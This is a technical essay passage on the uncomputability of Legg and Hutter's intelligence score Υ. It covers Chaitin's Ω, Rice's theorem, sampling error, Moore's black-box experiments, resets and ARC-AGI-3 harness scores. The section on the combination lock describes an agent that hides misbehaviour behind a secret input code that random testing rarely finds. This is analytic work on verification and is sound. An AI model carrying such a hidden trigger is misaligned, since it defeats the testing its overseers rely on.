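Legg and Hutter's formula weights each environment by $2^{-K(\mu)}$. If the sum includes each environment only once, the argument above fails. Whenever $q$ halts, $e_q$ defines the same environment, which gives a reward of 1 in the first cycle and 0 afterwards. All halting programs then share a single term, so another halting program does not change the sum.

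The score is still uncomputable, but now because $K$ is uncomputable. Suppose a program can list each environment exactly once, and the $i$th environment has weight $2^{-K(i)}$. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) shows that $2^{-K}$ is lower semicomputable, so the running total still rises to the score.

Suppose that for any number $m$ we could get an interval for the score narrower than $2^{-(m+2)}$. We could then run the approximation until its total is within $2^{-(m+2)}$ of the score, and continue until we find an environment that has given the agent at least 1/2 in reward and whose shortest known description is longer than $m$ bits. The search succeeds because infinitely many environments give at least 1/2 in reward and only finitely many have descriptions of $m$ bits or fewer.

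No description of $m$ bits or fewer can be found later for this environment, because it would raise the environment's weight from at most $2^{-(m+1)}$ to at least $2^{-m}$. With a reward of at least 1/2, the total would then rise by at least $2^{-(m+2)}$, which is more than the remaining error. So the environment's complexity is greater than $m$.

But the search is itself a short description of the environment it finds. As a program, it consists of some fixed code and the number $m$, which takes about $2\log_2 m$ bits. For $m$ = 1,000,000 that is about 40 bits plus the fixed code, far less than a million, which is a contradiction. This is a version of the Berry paradox, in which the phrase "the smallest number that nobody can define in under twenty words" defines that number in under twenty words.

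Anyone who could compute $K$ could solve the halting problem. *Chaitin Ω numbers and halting problems* (2009) cites Gregory Chaitin's 1995 note on this, "Program-size complexity computes the halting problem". To decide which $n$-bit programs halt, we can compute $K$ for every $2n$-bit string, then run all programs until each of these strings has been produced by a program of its minimal length. For large $n$, any $n$-bit program still running at that point never halts. If it did halt later, we could repeat the search with its running time as the time limit and pick out a string with a complexity of at least $2n$. The $n$-bit program plus some fixed code would then describe that string in far fewer than $2n$ bits, which is impossible.

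### The score as a halting probability

The best-known number of this kind is Chaitin's Ω, the probability that a universal prefix-free machine halts when coin tosses supply its program:

$$\Omega = \sum_{p \text{ halts}} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

In *Meta Math! The Quest for Omega*, Chaitin computes the $N$th approximation to Ω by running each program of up to $N$ bits for $N$ seconds and adding $1/2^k$ for each $k$-bit program that halts. The procedure for Υ does the same, except that it multiplies each weight by the reward earned.

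*Relativity of Depth and Sophistication* (Bédard, 2020) describes how the first $j$ binary digits of Ω determine whether each program of up to $j$ bits halts. We run the approximation until its first $j$ digits match those of Ω. After that, no other program of up to $j$ bits can halt, because its weight would take the sum past the true value. Twenty digits are enough for all of the roughly 2.1 million strings of up to 20 bits. Knowing how many programs of up to $j$ bits halt would work just as well. If the number were 611, we could run every program of up to $j$ bits in parallel until 611 had stopped, and the rest would never stop.

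Ω and Υ have more in common than the procedure. *Aspects of Chaitin's Omega* (Barmpalias, 2017) explains that every limit of a rising computable sequence of fractions between 0 and 1 is the halting probability of some prefix-free machine, though not always a universal one. Robert Solovay found that a good approximation to Ω yields a good approximation to any other number that a program can approach from below. Later work showed that only the halting probabilities of universal machines have this property.

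The version of Υ that sums over programs also has this property. When the running total is within $\varepsilon$ of an agent's score, the wrapped programs whose rewards are still missing from it have a combined weight of at most $\varepsilon$. The halting programs still missing from the sum for Ω then have a combined weight of at most $2^c\varepsilon$. So a good approximation to the score gives a good approximation to Ω, and through Ω to all the others. The score of any computable agent that always answers is therefore the Ω of some universal machine. The literature on Ω doesn't draw this conclusion about Υ, but its theorems apply to the score.

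Chaitin proved that a consistent formal theory can determine only finitely many digits of Ω if it contains basic arithmetic and an algorithm can list its axioms (cited in Barmpalias, Fang and Lewis-Pye, 2016, *Optimal asymptotic bounds on the oracle use in computations from Chaitin's Omega*). Each such theory can therefore determine an agent's score only to a limited precision. Solovay constructed a universal machine for which ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, determines no digits of Ω.

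People have computed some digits of Ω for more convenient machines. *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (2026) reports that computation and mathematical proof settled which programs of up to 84 bits halt on one explicit machine. This certified the first 64 binary digits of its Ω, leaving an error of about one part in 18 quintillion. A score with a tiny certified error is therefore conceivable on a well-chosen machine, but it would require proofs about particular programs, and there is no general method for finding the proofs needed for the next digit.

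### How long the waiting takes

Let $W(n)$ be the first stage at which the running total is less than $2^{-n}$ below the score. It is finite for every $n$. If a program could compute $W(n)$, or any upper bound on it, a tester could run the approximation to that stage and report that the error is less than $2^{-n}$. But the tester could then also decide whether any program $q$ halts, because by stage $W(\ell(q)+c)$ the wrapped program $e_q$ has either given its reward or never will.

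So no computable function is at least $W(n)$ for every $n$. For Ω, Barmpalias and colleagues state the stronger result that the waiting time eventually exceeds every computable function and stays above it. They state this for any increasing computable series that converges to Ω, so choosing a better series wouldn't avoid the problem.

The same holds for Υ. Suppose that some computable function $h$ is at least $W(n)$ for infinitely many $n$. For each such $n$, every halting program of up to $n - c$ bits halts within $h(n)$ steps. A program that contains $n$ can run all programs of up to $n - c$ bits for $h(n)$ steps and then print the first string that none of them has printed. That string has a complexity greater than $n - c$, but the program that prints it has only about $2\log_2 n$ bits plus a constant, which is a contradiction for large $n$.

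The longest time that any halting program of up to $n$ bits runs is one form of the busy beaver function, and it grows in the same way. *When are two algorithms the same?* (2025) proves that any number of steps at least this large has a complexity of at least $n - 2\log_2 n$ bits, minus a constant. For $n$ = 1,000, this is about 980 bits minus the constant. Unless the constant is very large, even a tower of a million 10s, each the exponent of the one below, is too small to be a safe time limit for programs of this length, because it has a short description.

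### An upper bound that stops falling

The running total is a lower bound on the score. We get an upper bound by adding the weight of every unresolved program, as if each were going to give the full reward of 1. In the four-program example, where the tester knows that each program gives a reward at most once, the bounds are as follows.

| Stage | Running total | Weight of unresolved programs | Upper bound |
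|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 40 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.625 | 0.125 | 0.75 |

The upper bound doesn't change at stage 1,000,000, because the third program outputs the full reward, which the bound already included. The bound then stays at 0.75 forever, so it is valid at every stage but never converges to the true score of 0.625. The difference of 0.125 is the weight of the fourth program, which never produces an output.

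If someone proves that the fourth program is stuck in a loop, the upper bound will fall to 0.625 and meet the running total, and the tester will know the score exactly. Each such proof lowers the bound by the program's weight. Legg and Veness suggest reducing the problem by choosing a reference machine on which non-halting programs are rare or easy to detect, and they delete pointless code such as empty loops from their environment programs. But no algorithm recognises every non-halting program, and none can produce a falling series of upper bounds that converges to the score, because such a series and the running total would together make the score computable.

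The example makes the upper bound look better than it is. In the full measure, a program that has given a reward of 0.6 could still give another 0.4 in a later cycle, so one reward doesn't settle its total. Each reward adds to the running total and reduces the allowance for future rewards by the same amount, so this simple upper bound stays at its starting value, the total weight of all the programs. Geometric discounting, which multiplies rewards by a further fixed factor below 1 in each cycle, would help with programs that keep responding because, as Legg and Veness point out, a tester can then calculate the maximum remaining reward. A program that doesn't respond would still keep the bound high.

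### Random sampling and the infinite number of environments

These difficulties can arise even with finitely many environments. The example above has only four programs, and its upper bound still gets stuck. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, argues that restricting definitions of AI to finite sets, which he considers adequate for a finite universe, avoids the mathematical problems of infinite sets. That restriction alone would not fix the upper bound in the example.

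For any fixed finite set of programs, some finite table correctly lists which of them answer, so in a formal sense an algorithm that reads the table can compute the score. However, no general method can find the right table. Limiting each program's memory helps, because a deterministic program with a fixed amount of memory has finitely many internal states and must either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself for ever.

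An infinite number of programs is in fact easy to deal with. A tester can toss coins to pick programs, run the agent once with each, and average the rewards. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* proposes a random sample of this kind as a way to handle the infinite set of environments. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives the error. If $N$ independent results all lie between 0 and 1, their average differs from the expected value by $\varepsilon$ or more with a probability of at most

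$$2e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}$$

With $N$ = 10,000, this probability is 5% for $\varepsilon \approx 0.014$. The figure doesn't depend on the number or length of the programs. Reducing $\varepsilon$ to 0.001 at the same probability would take about 1.8 million samples.

This assumes that the tester can find out the reward for each program drawn. In the example, suppose the tester draws 10,000 programs and stops each one after 1,000 steps. About 2,500 of the draws will be the third or fourth program, and all of these will be silent. If silence counts as 0, the average will be about 0.50, give or take 0.014. This is a quite accurate estimate of what the agent earns within 1,000 steps, but the true score is 0.625, well outside that range.

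To get a valid range for the score itself, the tester would have to count each silent draw as 0 for the lower end and as 1 for the upper end. The range then runs from about 0.49 to 0.76. A larger sample can shrink the 0.014 margin at each end, but not the 0.25 that comes from the silent draws.

The tester could also discard the silent programs and draw others. Legg and Veness do this with programs that exceed their limit, because they see little practical difference between a program that never halts and one that runs for too long. In the example, the average would then be 0.50/0.75, or about 0.67, which is above the true score of 0.625. Raising the limit to a million steps makes the average 0.625/0.875, or about 0.71, which is even further from the true score, although Legg and Veness expect better hardware to allow higher limits and more accurate estimates. Discarding programs measures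 a different quantity, the expected reward given that the program answers. That may be sensible to measure, but a tester who uses it to estimate Υ would have to multiply it by the weight of the programs that answer, which is a halting probability.

Removing the time limit would cause another problem, even if every program eventually answered. The average time needed to simulate a random environment is infinite. *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories* objects to the measure on this ground, though it describes the average as enormous rather than infinite. The slowest halting program of up to $n$ bits is drawn with probability at least $2^{-n}$, and its running time grows faster than any computable function of $n$, including $2^n$. Its contribution to the average therefore grows without limit as $n$ increases.

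The tester can't calculate what share of the silent programs will answer later the way *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt* does, because that calculation requires knowing whether each program eventually stops. The paper gives an example with the eight programs of 3 bits. Two stop at step 1, four stop later, and two never stop. After step 5, six programs are still running and four of them will eventually stop, so the chance that any given one of the six stops is 2/3.

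### Rankings under approximation

A tester may only want to know which of two agents is better. Let agent A be the agent from the example. Agent B earns 0.9 from the first program, 0.4 from the second and nothing from the third, after the same numbers of steps.

| Stage | Agent A | Agent B | Leader | Weight of unresolved programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.45 | B by 0.15 | 0.50 |
| 40 | 0.50 | 0.55 | B by 0.05 | 0.25 |
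| 1,000,000 | 0.625 | 0.55 | A by 0.075 | 0.125 |

B leads for almost a million stages and then falls behind A. The tester can't rule out another reversal. If the fourth program halted and gave B a reward of 1 and A a reward of 0, B would finish ahead with a score of 0.675.

In this example, a lead can't be reversed once it exceeds the weight of the unresolved programs. If A were ahead by 0.2 at stage 1,000,000, the fourth program couldn't change the order. So the approximation can settle comparisons where the scores differ by more than the weight of the programs that stay unresolved. In the full measure, without discounting, the tester can never rule out a reversal, because every program may still give B the rest of its full reward and A nothing more.

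Testing both agents on the same programs doesn't solve this. Legg and Veness do so to prevent one agent from winning because its sample was easier, and this does reduce that kind of error. It also cancels programs like $e_q$, which reward every agent equally. But we can change $e_q$ so that, once $q$ halts, it rewards only agents whose first action was "up". If A starts with "up" and B with "down", the new program adds its full weight to A's side of the comparison if $q$ halts, and nothing if it doesn't.

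Ties make ranking harder still. Leike and Hutter prove that how well an algorithm can compare two numbers depends on how computable they are. If both numbers are computable, an algorithm can confirm that one is larger, but in general it can't confirm that they are equal, because a later digit might always differ. If the numbers are only limit computable, it can't confirm that one is larger either. It can make guesses that eventually settle if one agent has the higher score, but we can't tell when they have settled. If the scores are equal, both running totals rise to the same value, and which total is larger may keep changing forever.

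## When the agent is given as a program

Even in a trivial environment, the halting problem returns if the agent is a program, because the agent may never act. Suppose an environment has one button, and pressing it in the first cycle earns a reward of 1, while nothing else earns anything. For any program $q$, a programmer can write an agent $A_q$ that first runs $q$ and, if $q$ finishes, presses the button in every cycle. If $q$ runs forever, $A_q$ never takes its first action.

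The agent's total reward is 1 if $q$ halts and 0 if it doesn't. An algorithm that could decide from any agent's code whether the agent earns more than 0 here would solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists. A tester can confirm a positive reward by running $A_q$ until it presses the button, but can't confirm a reward of 0 by running it for any length of time.

Here the proof limits even rough estimates, whereas on the environment side one program's halting changes the score only by that program's tiny weight. If $q$ halts, $A_q$ takes the same actions as an agent that presses the button without running anything first, so it gets that agent's full score under Υ. If $q$ never halts, $A_q$ scores 0. The same construction works with any other agent in place of the button-presser. Let $S$ be the highest score that agent programs can reach or come arbitrarily close to. Guessing $S/2$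 for every program is never wrong by more than $S/2$, and no algorithm can guarantee a smaller error for all agent programs.

A program that stops producing actions isn't an agent in Legg and Hutter's sense, because their agents always have a next action. The simplest convention is to count the reward the program has already earned and add no more, as the running total from below already does. To exclude these programs, a tester would have to know which programs always produce a next action, and no algorithm can determine this for agents or environments.

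### Rice's theorem

The button example is a special case of a theorem that Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved for sets of numbers that a program can list. In its usual form, the theorem concerns yes-or-no questions about what a program does. If the answer is "yes" for some programs and "no" for others, no algorithm answers the question correctly for every program. For example, no algorithm can determine for every program whether it ever outputs the letter X. The theorem does not apply to questions about how the code is written, such as whether it is longer than 1,000 lines, which anyone can answer by counting.

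The proof uses the same construction as the button agent. Suppose the answer is "no" for a program that never outputs anything and "yes" for some program $g$. For any program $q$, we can write a program that runs $q$ first and then behaves like $g$. The answer for this new program is "yes" if and only if $q$ halts, so an algorithm that always answered correctly would solve the halting problem. If the answer for the silent program is "yes", the same argument works with a $g$ for which the answer is "no".

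Υ depends only on the agent's actions, so whether an agent program scores above a threshold $c$ depends only on what the program does. The silent program scores 0. Therefore, if $c$ is at least 0 and some agent program scores above it, no algorithm can decide for every agent program whether its score is above $c$.

Comparing two agents is no easier. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) consider an automated gate that should accept an update to an AI agent exactly when the new version is better. They note that the impossibility of a perfect gate is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem, but their proof also constructs a program on which a given gate fails. In the button environment, let $p$ be an agent that never presses the button, and let $r$ be an agent that runs the gate on the pair $(p, r)$ and then acts to make the verdict wrong. Kleene's recursion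 theorem lets a program use its own code in this way. If the gate accepts $r$ as better, $r$ doesn't press the button and only ties with $p$. If the gate rejects $r$, $r$ presses the button and does better than $p$.

Letting the gate toss coins doesn't help. If a gate always halts and errs with probability at most 1/3 on every pair, a program can simulate all its possible coin tosses and return the more probable verdict. That program is a gate that never errs and tosses no coins. Moser and colleagues also point out that the argument applies to any score that depends only on the agent's behaviour, including expected reward in an environment.

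Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but as Fox (2024) stresses in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, it doesn't prevent anyone from settling the question for a particular program. A perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as in 6 = 1 + 2 + 3. An agent that searches for an even perfect number before pressing the button will find 6 almost at once. If it searches for an odd one, its score will stay unknown until mathematicians prove whether any exist, which is an old open problem.

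Software engineers also prove that programs halt. In *Proving Program Termination*, Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko (2011) argue against the popular belief that this is always impossible, and describe a method that handles large programs by building the proof in parts. A tool that may answer "unknown" doesn't conflict with Rice's theorem. It could answer "unknown" every time, so its usefulness depends on how often it gives a definite answer.

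However, no reliable formal system can prove zero reward for every agent $A_q$ that has it. If one could, a tester could solve the halting problem by running the agent and searching through all proofs at the same time, since one of the two would eventually give the answer. Moser and colleagues similarly conclude that a gate accepting updates only with a checked proof of improvement never accepts a bad update but misses infinitely many good ones.

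### The code, one answer and all the answers

A program's code is finite, and an agent that always answers gives each answer after finitely many steps. Questions about such an agent can still be undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers them correctly in every case. Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, distinguishes a program's code, what the program does when it runs, and a property defined from that behaviour, which are easy to confuse.

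A reader can check facts about the code itself, such as its length, but some facts about what the program does are uncomputable even though its code is finite. Lu gives the example of a universal machine, where no algorithm can determine, for every input, whether the machine will halt.

A single answer is computable if we limit the number of steps. We run the program for that many steps and record either its answer or a timeout. Lu applies this to a language model with fixed parameters, no outside access and no randomness in its choice of words. The response to each prompt is computable, even though the number of possible prompts is unlimited.

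A property of all the answers can be undecidable even when every answer is computable. For example, a program can take a number $n$ and answer 1 if another program $q$ halts within $n$ steps and 0 otherwise. It always answers, because it runs $q$ for at most $n$ steps. But deciding whether it ever answers 1 means deciding whether $q$ halts. Lu notes of a closely related example that an answer of 0 now doesn't guarantee that the answer will remain 0.

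We can turn this program into an agent $B_q$ that acts in every cycle. In cycle $n$ it runs $q$ for $n$ steps and presses the button if $q$ has finished by then. The environment gives a reward of 1 for the first press, whenever it comes, and nothing after that. The total reward is again 1 if $q$ halts and 0 if it doesn't. So the score remains undecidable even if the agent is guaranteed to act in every cycle, and estimating it with an error below 1/2 would again solve the halting problem.

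If the first press instead gives a reward of $2^{-n}$ in cycle $n$, the total reward becomes computable. After 20 cycles without a press, the agent can receive at most $2^{-21}$, or about half a millionth, so a tester who stops there knows the total to that accuracy. It is still undecidable whether the total is exactly zero.

Lu proves a related result about two programs that always answer. Suppose we want a finite list of test inputs such that, if the programs agree on the list, they agree on every input. Such a list always exists, because one input where the programs differ is enough, and if they never differ, any list will do. But no algorithm can produce a valid list for every pair of programs. To see why, compare a program that always answers 0 with the one that answers 1 once $q$ has halted. If $q$ halts, a valid list must include a number $n$ on which the second program answers 1,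 so running that program on the whole list would decide whether $q$ halts. The difficulty comes from pairs that never differ, since if we know that two programs differ, we can try inputs one by one until we find a difference.

### Is intelligence an undecidable trait?

Several papers have used Rice's theorem or the halting problem to argue that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI system is intelligent, safe or containable. Fox disputes part of this. He assumes that every intelligent machine runs a program that a Turing machine could run, and asks what an algorithm can decide about an arbitrary Turing machine.

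Fox calls any set of Turing machines a trait. A trait is semantic if it depends only on which output the machine gives for each input, and Rice's theorem applies only to semantic traits. Fox argues that intelligence probably isn't semantic, because speed matters too. If ChatGPT had needed a year for every reply, people would probably have thought it less intelligent, however good the replies were. He conjectures that all intelligent machines meet some common time limit, which may grow with the length of the input. If he is right, intelligence isn't semantic and Rice's theorem doesn't apply to it, so Fox concludes that whether intelligence is decidable is an open question.

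This doesn't help with Υ, which counts rewards per cycle regardless of how long the agent computes between cycles. A very slow agent gets the same score as a fast one that takes the same actions. Scoring above $c$ is therefore a semantic property, so Rice's theorem applies.

Even for Fox's notion of intelligence, a time limit doesn't make the trait decidable. He shows that a trait can be undecidable without being semantic, using the example of the set of machines that have exactly $n$ internal states and halt on every input. His conjecture about time limits also nearly implies that intelligence is undecidable, although he doesn't draw this conclusion. Given an intelligent machine $M$, we can build a variant of it for each program $q$. On an input of $n$ symbols, the variant first runs $q$ for $n$ steps. If $q$ hasn't finished by then, the variant answers as $M$ would. Otherwise, it loops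 forever.

If $q$ never halts, the variant gives all of $M$'s answers after a modest delay, so it should still count as intelligent. If $q$ halts, the variant never answers any sufficiently long input, so it breaks every time limit and, by Fox's conjecture, isn't intelligent. An algorithm that recognised intelligent machines would therefore solve the halting problem. The only other assumption is that some intelligent machine would still be intelligent after such a delay.

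### Agents that provably halt

The premise that the machine is arbitrary is easier to dispute. Developers choose what goes into their programs, so they can restrict themselves to programs with proven properties. Fox himself quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who points out that humanity's task is not to control a machine that arrives as a finished black box.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) develop this reply in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They accept that alignment is undecidable for arbitrary AI systems, where a system is aligned if a given computable function, the judge, approves every output it produces. They propose building systems from components with proven properties, and they want every system to be guaranteed to halt.

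A neural network with a fixed number of layers is guaranteed to halt because it carries out a fixed number of operations. If its input always has $L$ bits, a tester can run it on all $2^L$ possible inputs and apply the judge to each output. Alignment is then decidable, but this test is hardly practical. An input of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of plain text, has around $10^{301}$ possible values. To reduce the computation, Melo and colleagues suggest running the judge while the system is in use and replacing any output it rejects with one the judge is known to approve.

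Loops can break the guarantee that an agent halts. A language model generates text piece by piece until it produces an end marker, which it may never do, so developers stop it after a fixed number of steps. An agent program that calls the model repeatedly adds an outer loop, which may run forever even though each call halts. Ending the whole run after a fixed number of steps restores the guarantee. Melo and colleagues make clear that guaranteed halting makes alignment decidable but does not ensure it.

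They also claim that guaranteed halting makes other properties of the system decidable. This is true of their neural network, but only because its inputs have a fixed length. $B_q$ halts in every cycle, yet no algorithm can decide for every such agent whether it will ever press the button. An agent's input is its whole history, which grows with each cycle, so decidability also requires a limit on the number of cycles. Moser and colleagues give conditions under which expected reward over a fixed number of cycles is computable, including a cap on the agent's computation per step.

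In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) claims that no algorithm can infallibly, completely and tractably certify the safe behaviour of a highly expressive system, even over the class of all finite hardware configurations. The claim relies on Trakhtenbrot's theorem, by which no algorithm can decide for every statement of first-order logic whether some finite structure satisfies it. This is compatible with the exhaustive check that Melo and colleagues describe, because a tester can in principle check any one finite system but can't go through infinitely many sizes.

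Any list of approved programs that are guaranteed to halt also leaves out some behaviour that a halting program could produce, by the same argument that ruled out a list of all computable measures. If an algorithm lists programs that take a number and always halt with a number as the answer, a new program can take $n$, run the $n$th listed program on $n$, and add 1 to its answer. The new program always halts, but it gives a different answer from the $n$th listed program on input $n$, so its behaviour matches nothing on the list. This may matter little to a developer who only needs one good system.

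A tester evaluating someone else's agent can't choose its design. The tester could require a proof that the agent always answers, but that would exclude agents that always answer but come without a proof. The tester could also cut the agent off after a time limit, but that changes what the score measures. Even with a proof about the agent, the problem of environment programs that never answer remains.

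## When the agent is known only by its behaviour

A tester often has no code to examine. A company may offer its AI system only through an online interface, and nobody has the source code of an animal or a person. The tester can then only send the agent observations and rewards and record its actions. Engineers call such a system a black box.

The procedure that approximates Υ from below with a running total also works on a black box, because it runs the agent without reading its code. If the agent randomises, however, the tester can't set its coin tosses, and so can't average over every possible sequence of them as the original procedure does. Repeated runs then give an estimate with a statistical error instead of a certain lower bound. A harder problem is how much the tester can infer, from any number of runs, about behaviour that hasn't occurred yet.

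### Moore's experiments

The mathematician Edward Moore studied this problem in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956). A sequential machine has a finite number of internal states. The current state determines the output, and the current state and the input together determine the next state. The experimenter chooses the inputs and sees the outputs but can't open the machine. If the machine is an agent, the inputs are observations and rewards and the outputs are actions.

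Moore proved that no finite experiment identifies a machine about which nothing is known in advance. Whatever the experiment, some other machine would have given the same outputs but would behave differently in a further experiment. Suppose a machine has answered 0 to each of 1,000 inputs. It may always answer 0, or it may count its inputs and answer 1 from input 1,001 on. If it answers 0 to the next input, that rules out the second possibility, but it may still be a machine that counts to 2,000 before answering 1.

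These rivals need more and more states, since a machine needs about 1,000 states to count to 1,000. If the experimenter knows that the machine has at most $n$ states, only finitely many rivals remain, and a finite test can rule out all the wrong ones. Moore showed that if two machines with at most $n$ states each differ at all, they differ on some sequence of at most $2n-1$ inputs.

To see why, we can pool the states of both machines, which gives at most $2n$ states, and group together those that no sequence of $k$ inputs can tell apart. We then increase $k$ by one at a time. If an increase splits no group, no later increase will either, because two states that take $k+2$ inputs to separate would lead, after one input, to two states that take $k+1$, and those would already have split a group. So every increase must split a group until the splitting ends for good, and $2n$ states allow at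 most $2n-1$ splits.

With two possible inputs and $n = 3$, the tester therefore needs to try only the 32 sequences of five inputs, restarting the machine before each. The results determine the machine's behaviour on every sequence, however long. With $n = 21$, the same method needs about 2.2 trillion sequences.

The limit on the number of states has to come from outside the test, for example from the size of the machine's memory. That limit is rarely small enough to help. One kilobyte of memory can be in more than $10^{2466}$ states.

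### The combination lock

For many machines, choosing inputs cleverly is much faster than trying every sequence. The standard hard case, from Moore's paper, is a combination lock.

Suppose a lock has two buttons, 0 and 1, and a 20-bit code. Its 21 states record how much of the code the tester has entered correctly so far. It shows "closed" in every state except the last, so a correct digit looks the same as a wrong one, and a failed attempt rules out only one sequence. In the worst case, the tester has to try all 1,048,576 possible codes. If the lock clicked after each correct digit, the tester would find the code after at most 20 wrong presses.

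Each extra bit doubles the number of attempts that may be needed to open the lock. A 40-bit lock has only 41 states, but at a million attempts a second it could take almost 13 days to open. A 60-bit lock could take more than 36,000 years.

An agent can contain such a lock, behaving normally until its observations spell out the code and then doing something else. Apart from the code itself, the lock takes five bits of memory, enough to distinguish 21 states.

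Suppose a tester tries 10,000 random 20-bit sequences on this agent and sees nothing unusual. The chance that one of them would have been the code is about 1%. If more than 3 in every 10,000 sequences triggered odd behaviour, the chance of seeing none in this test would be below 5%. The tester can therefore conclude with fair confidence, and correctly, that the behaviour is rarer than that among random sequences. But someone who knows the code can make the agent misbehave every time.

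Υ gives the lock little weight, because an environment that sends a typical 20-bit code needs a program about 20 bits longer than one that doesn't, and so gets about a millionth of the weight. A code with a short description, such as twenty zeros, would affect the score more.

### How discounting shortens a test

Discounting removes the other kind of rival, the machine that behaves well for a long time and then changes. If each cycle's reward counts 0.99 times as much as the one before, the share of the total weight that lies after cycle $m$ is

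$$\frac{\sum_{k>m} 0.99^k}{\sum_{k\ge 1} 0.99^k} = 0.99^m$$

This falls below 1% at $m = 459$. A tester who stops after that many cycles knows the agent's discounted total in that environment to within 1% of the maximum, whatever the agent does afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.9 the tester can stop after 44 cycles, and with 0.999 after 4,603.

The number of internal states no longer matters for this purpose. A machine that changes its behaviour after 1,000 cycles could still fit all the tester's data, but the change can move the discounted total by at most $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.00004. The tester also doesn't have to try every sequence of observations. If neither the agent nor the environment randomises, the score in that environment depends on a single history, which one run produces.

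A user may care a great deal about what the score leaves out. Someone who runs the agent for 10,000 cycles would get the tested behaviour for 1,000 cycles and the untested behaviour for 9,000. Raising the discount factor to about 0.99954 would keep all but 1% of the weight within those 10,000 cycles, but the test would then also have to last 10,000 cycles.

Legg and Hutter's measure has no discount rate, so it has no such stopping point. Discounting also doesn't solve the problem of an agent that has gone silent, because it applies per interaction cycle rather than by elapsed time.

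### Why the agent has to start afresh

Moore distinguished experiments on a single copy of a machine from experiments on several identical copies, all starting in the same state. Several copies can reveal behaviour that a single copy cannot, however long the experiment runs. For example, a machine might answer 0 for ever if its first input is 0, and 1 for ever if its first input is 1. An experimenter with one copy can see only one of these behaviours, but a second copy or a reset button would let them see the other.

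Legg and Hutter's formula requires the agent to be reset before every environment, because each $V_\mu^\pi$ is the reward of an agent that starts with an empty history. If a tester went through the environments from short programs to long ones without resetting the agent, the result would depend on the order.

For example, an agent might face two environments that each last ten cycles. One gives a reward of 0.1 whenever the agent presses the left button, and the other gives the same reward for the right button. The agent presses whichever button has the higher average reward so far. It counts an untried button as averaging 0.05 and chooses left in a tie.

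| Procedure | "Left pays" | "Right pays" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset before each environment | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| No reset, "left pays" first | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| No reset, "right pays" first | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

With a reset, the agent finds the right button after one wasted press. Without a reset, it keeps pressing the old button for all ten cycles of the next environment because that button worked well before. Memory can also raise a score, since an agent that remembers earlier environments might work out where it is in a fixed list and, if its designer knew the list, give stored answers.

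People can't be reset, so psychologists have to limit the problem in other ways. Legg and Hutter say a good intelligence test should be repeatable, meaning that someone who retakes it soon afterwards shouldn't do much better. For a language model, a new conversation usually works as a reset, unless the system keeps notes or files from earlier ones.

Resetting the agent between tasks arguably hides part of its intelligence, namely its ability to learn from one task to the next. To measure this ability, a tester can treat a series of tasks as one long environment and reset the agent only between series. The rules for what the agent may carry forward within a series then become part of the test, and they can change the result a great deal.

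### One model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games for testing AI systems. The player gets no instructions and has to find out by experiment what the actions do and what counts as winning, much like an agent in one of Legg and Hutter's unknown environments. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score for each level is the square of the ratio of a human baseline's action count to the system's, so a system that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 gets 1%. As with Υ, the scoring does not penalise computation between actions.

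A language model can't play these games without a harness, which is software that passes it the state of the game, relays its moves and determines what it remembers. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for the same model in two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its models to keep the model's reasoning between requests and condense long conversations, so the model can build on earlier work.

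| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores, published on the same day, were 62.7% at about $26,000 and 99.9% at about $19,000. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the model scored 34 points higher in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none" than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. Formally, the same model in two harnesses is two agents, because the rule that maps the history to the next action is different. "Astra's score" is therefore ambiguous unless the harness is specified.

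ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies on equal terms, and the adapter to measure what a model can do with the tools its provider built. Comparing a score from one with a score from the other is misleading. TNW reports that many outlets compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol's figure came from the Standard harness.

Sol's own score had already been shown to depend on the set-up. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described the effect of retaining the model's reasoning and condensing old context. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives the new score as 38.3%, compared with the official 7.8%. The settings clearly raised the score, but a rise from 7.8% to 38.3% would be almost fivefold and OpenAI claims a threefold one, so the two figures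 probably come from different sets of games.

A harness can also contain the solution. The Decoder describes tests with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game for which people had built a harness by hand and 0% on an unfamiliar game. The 97.1% partly reflects the work of the people who built the harness. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, rejects harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark. The Decoder reports that he accepts general settings that are open to every customer, as long as the tester states the settings and the cost.

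### Three time horizons for one model

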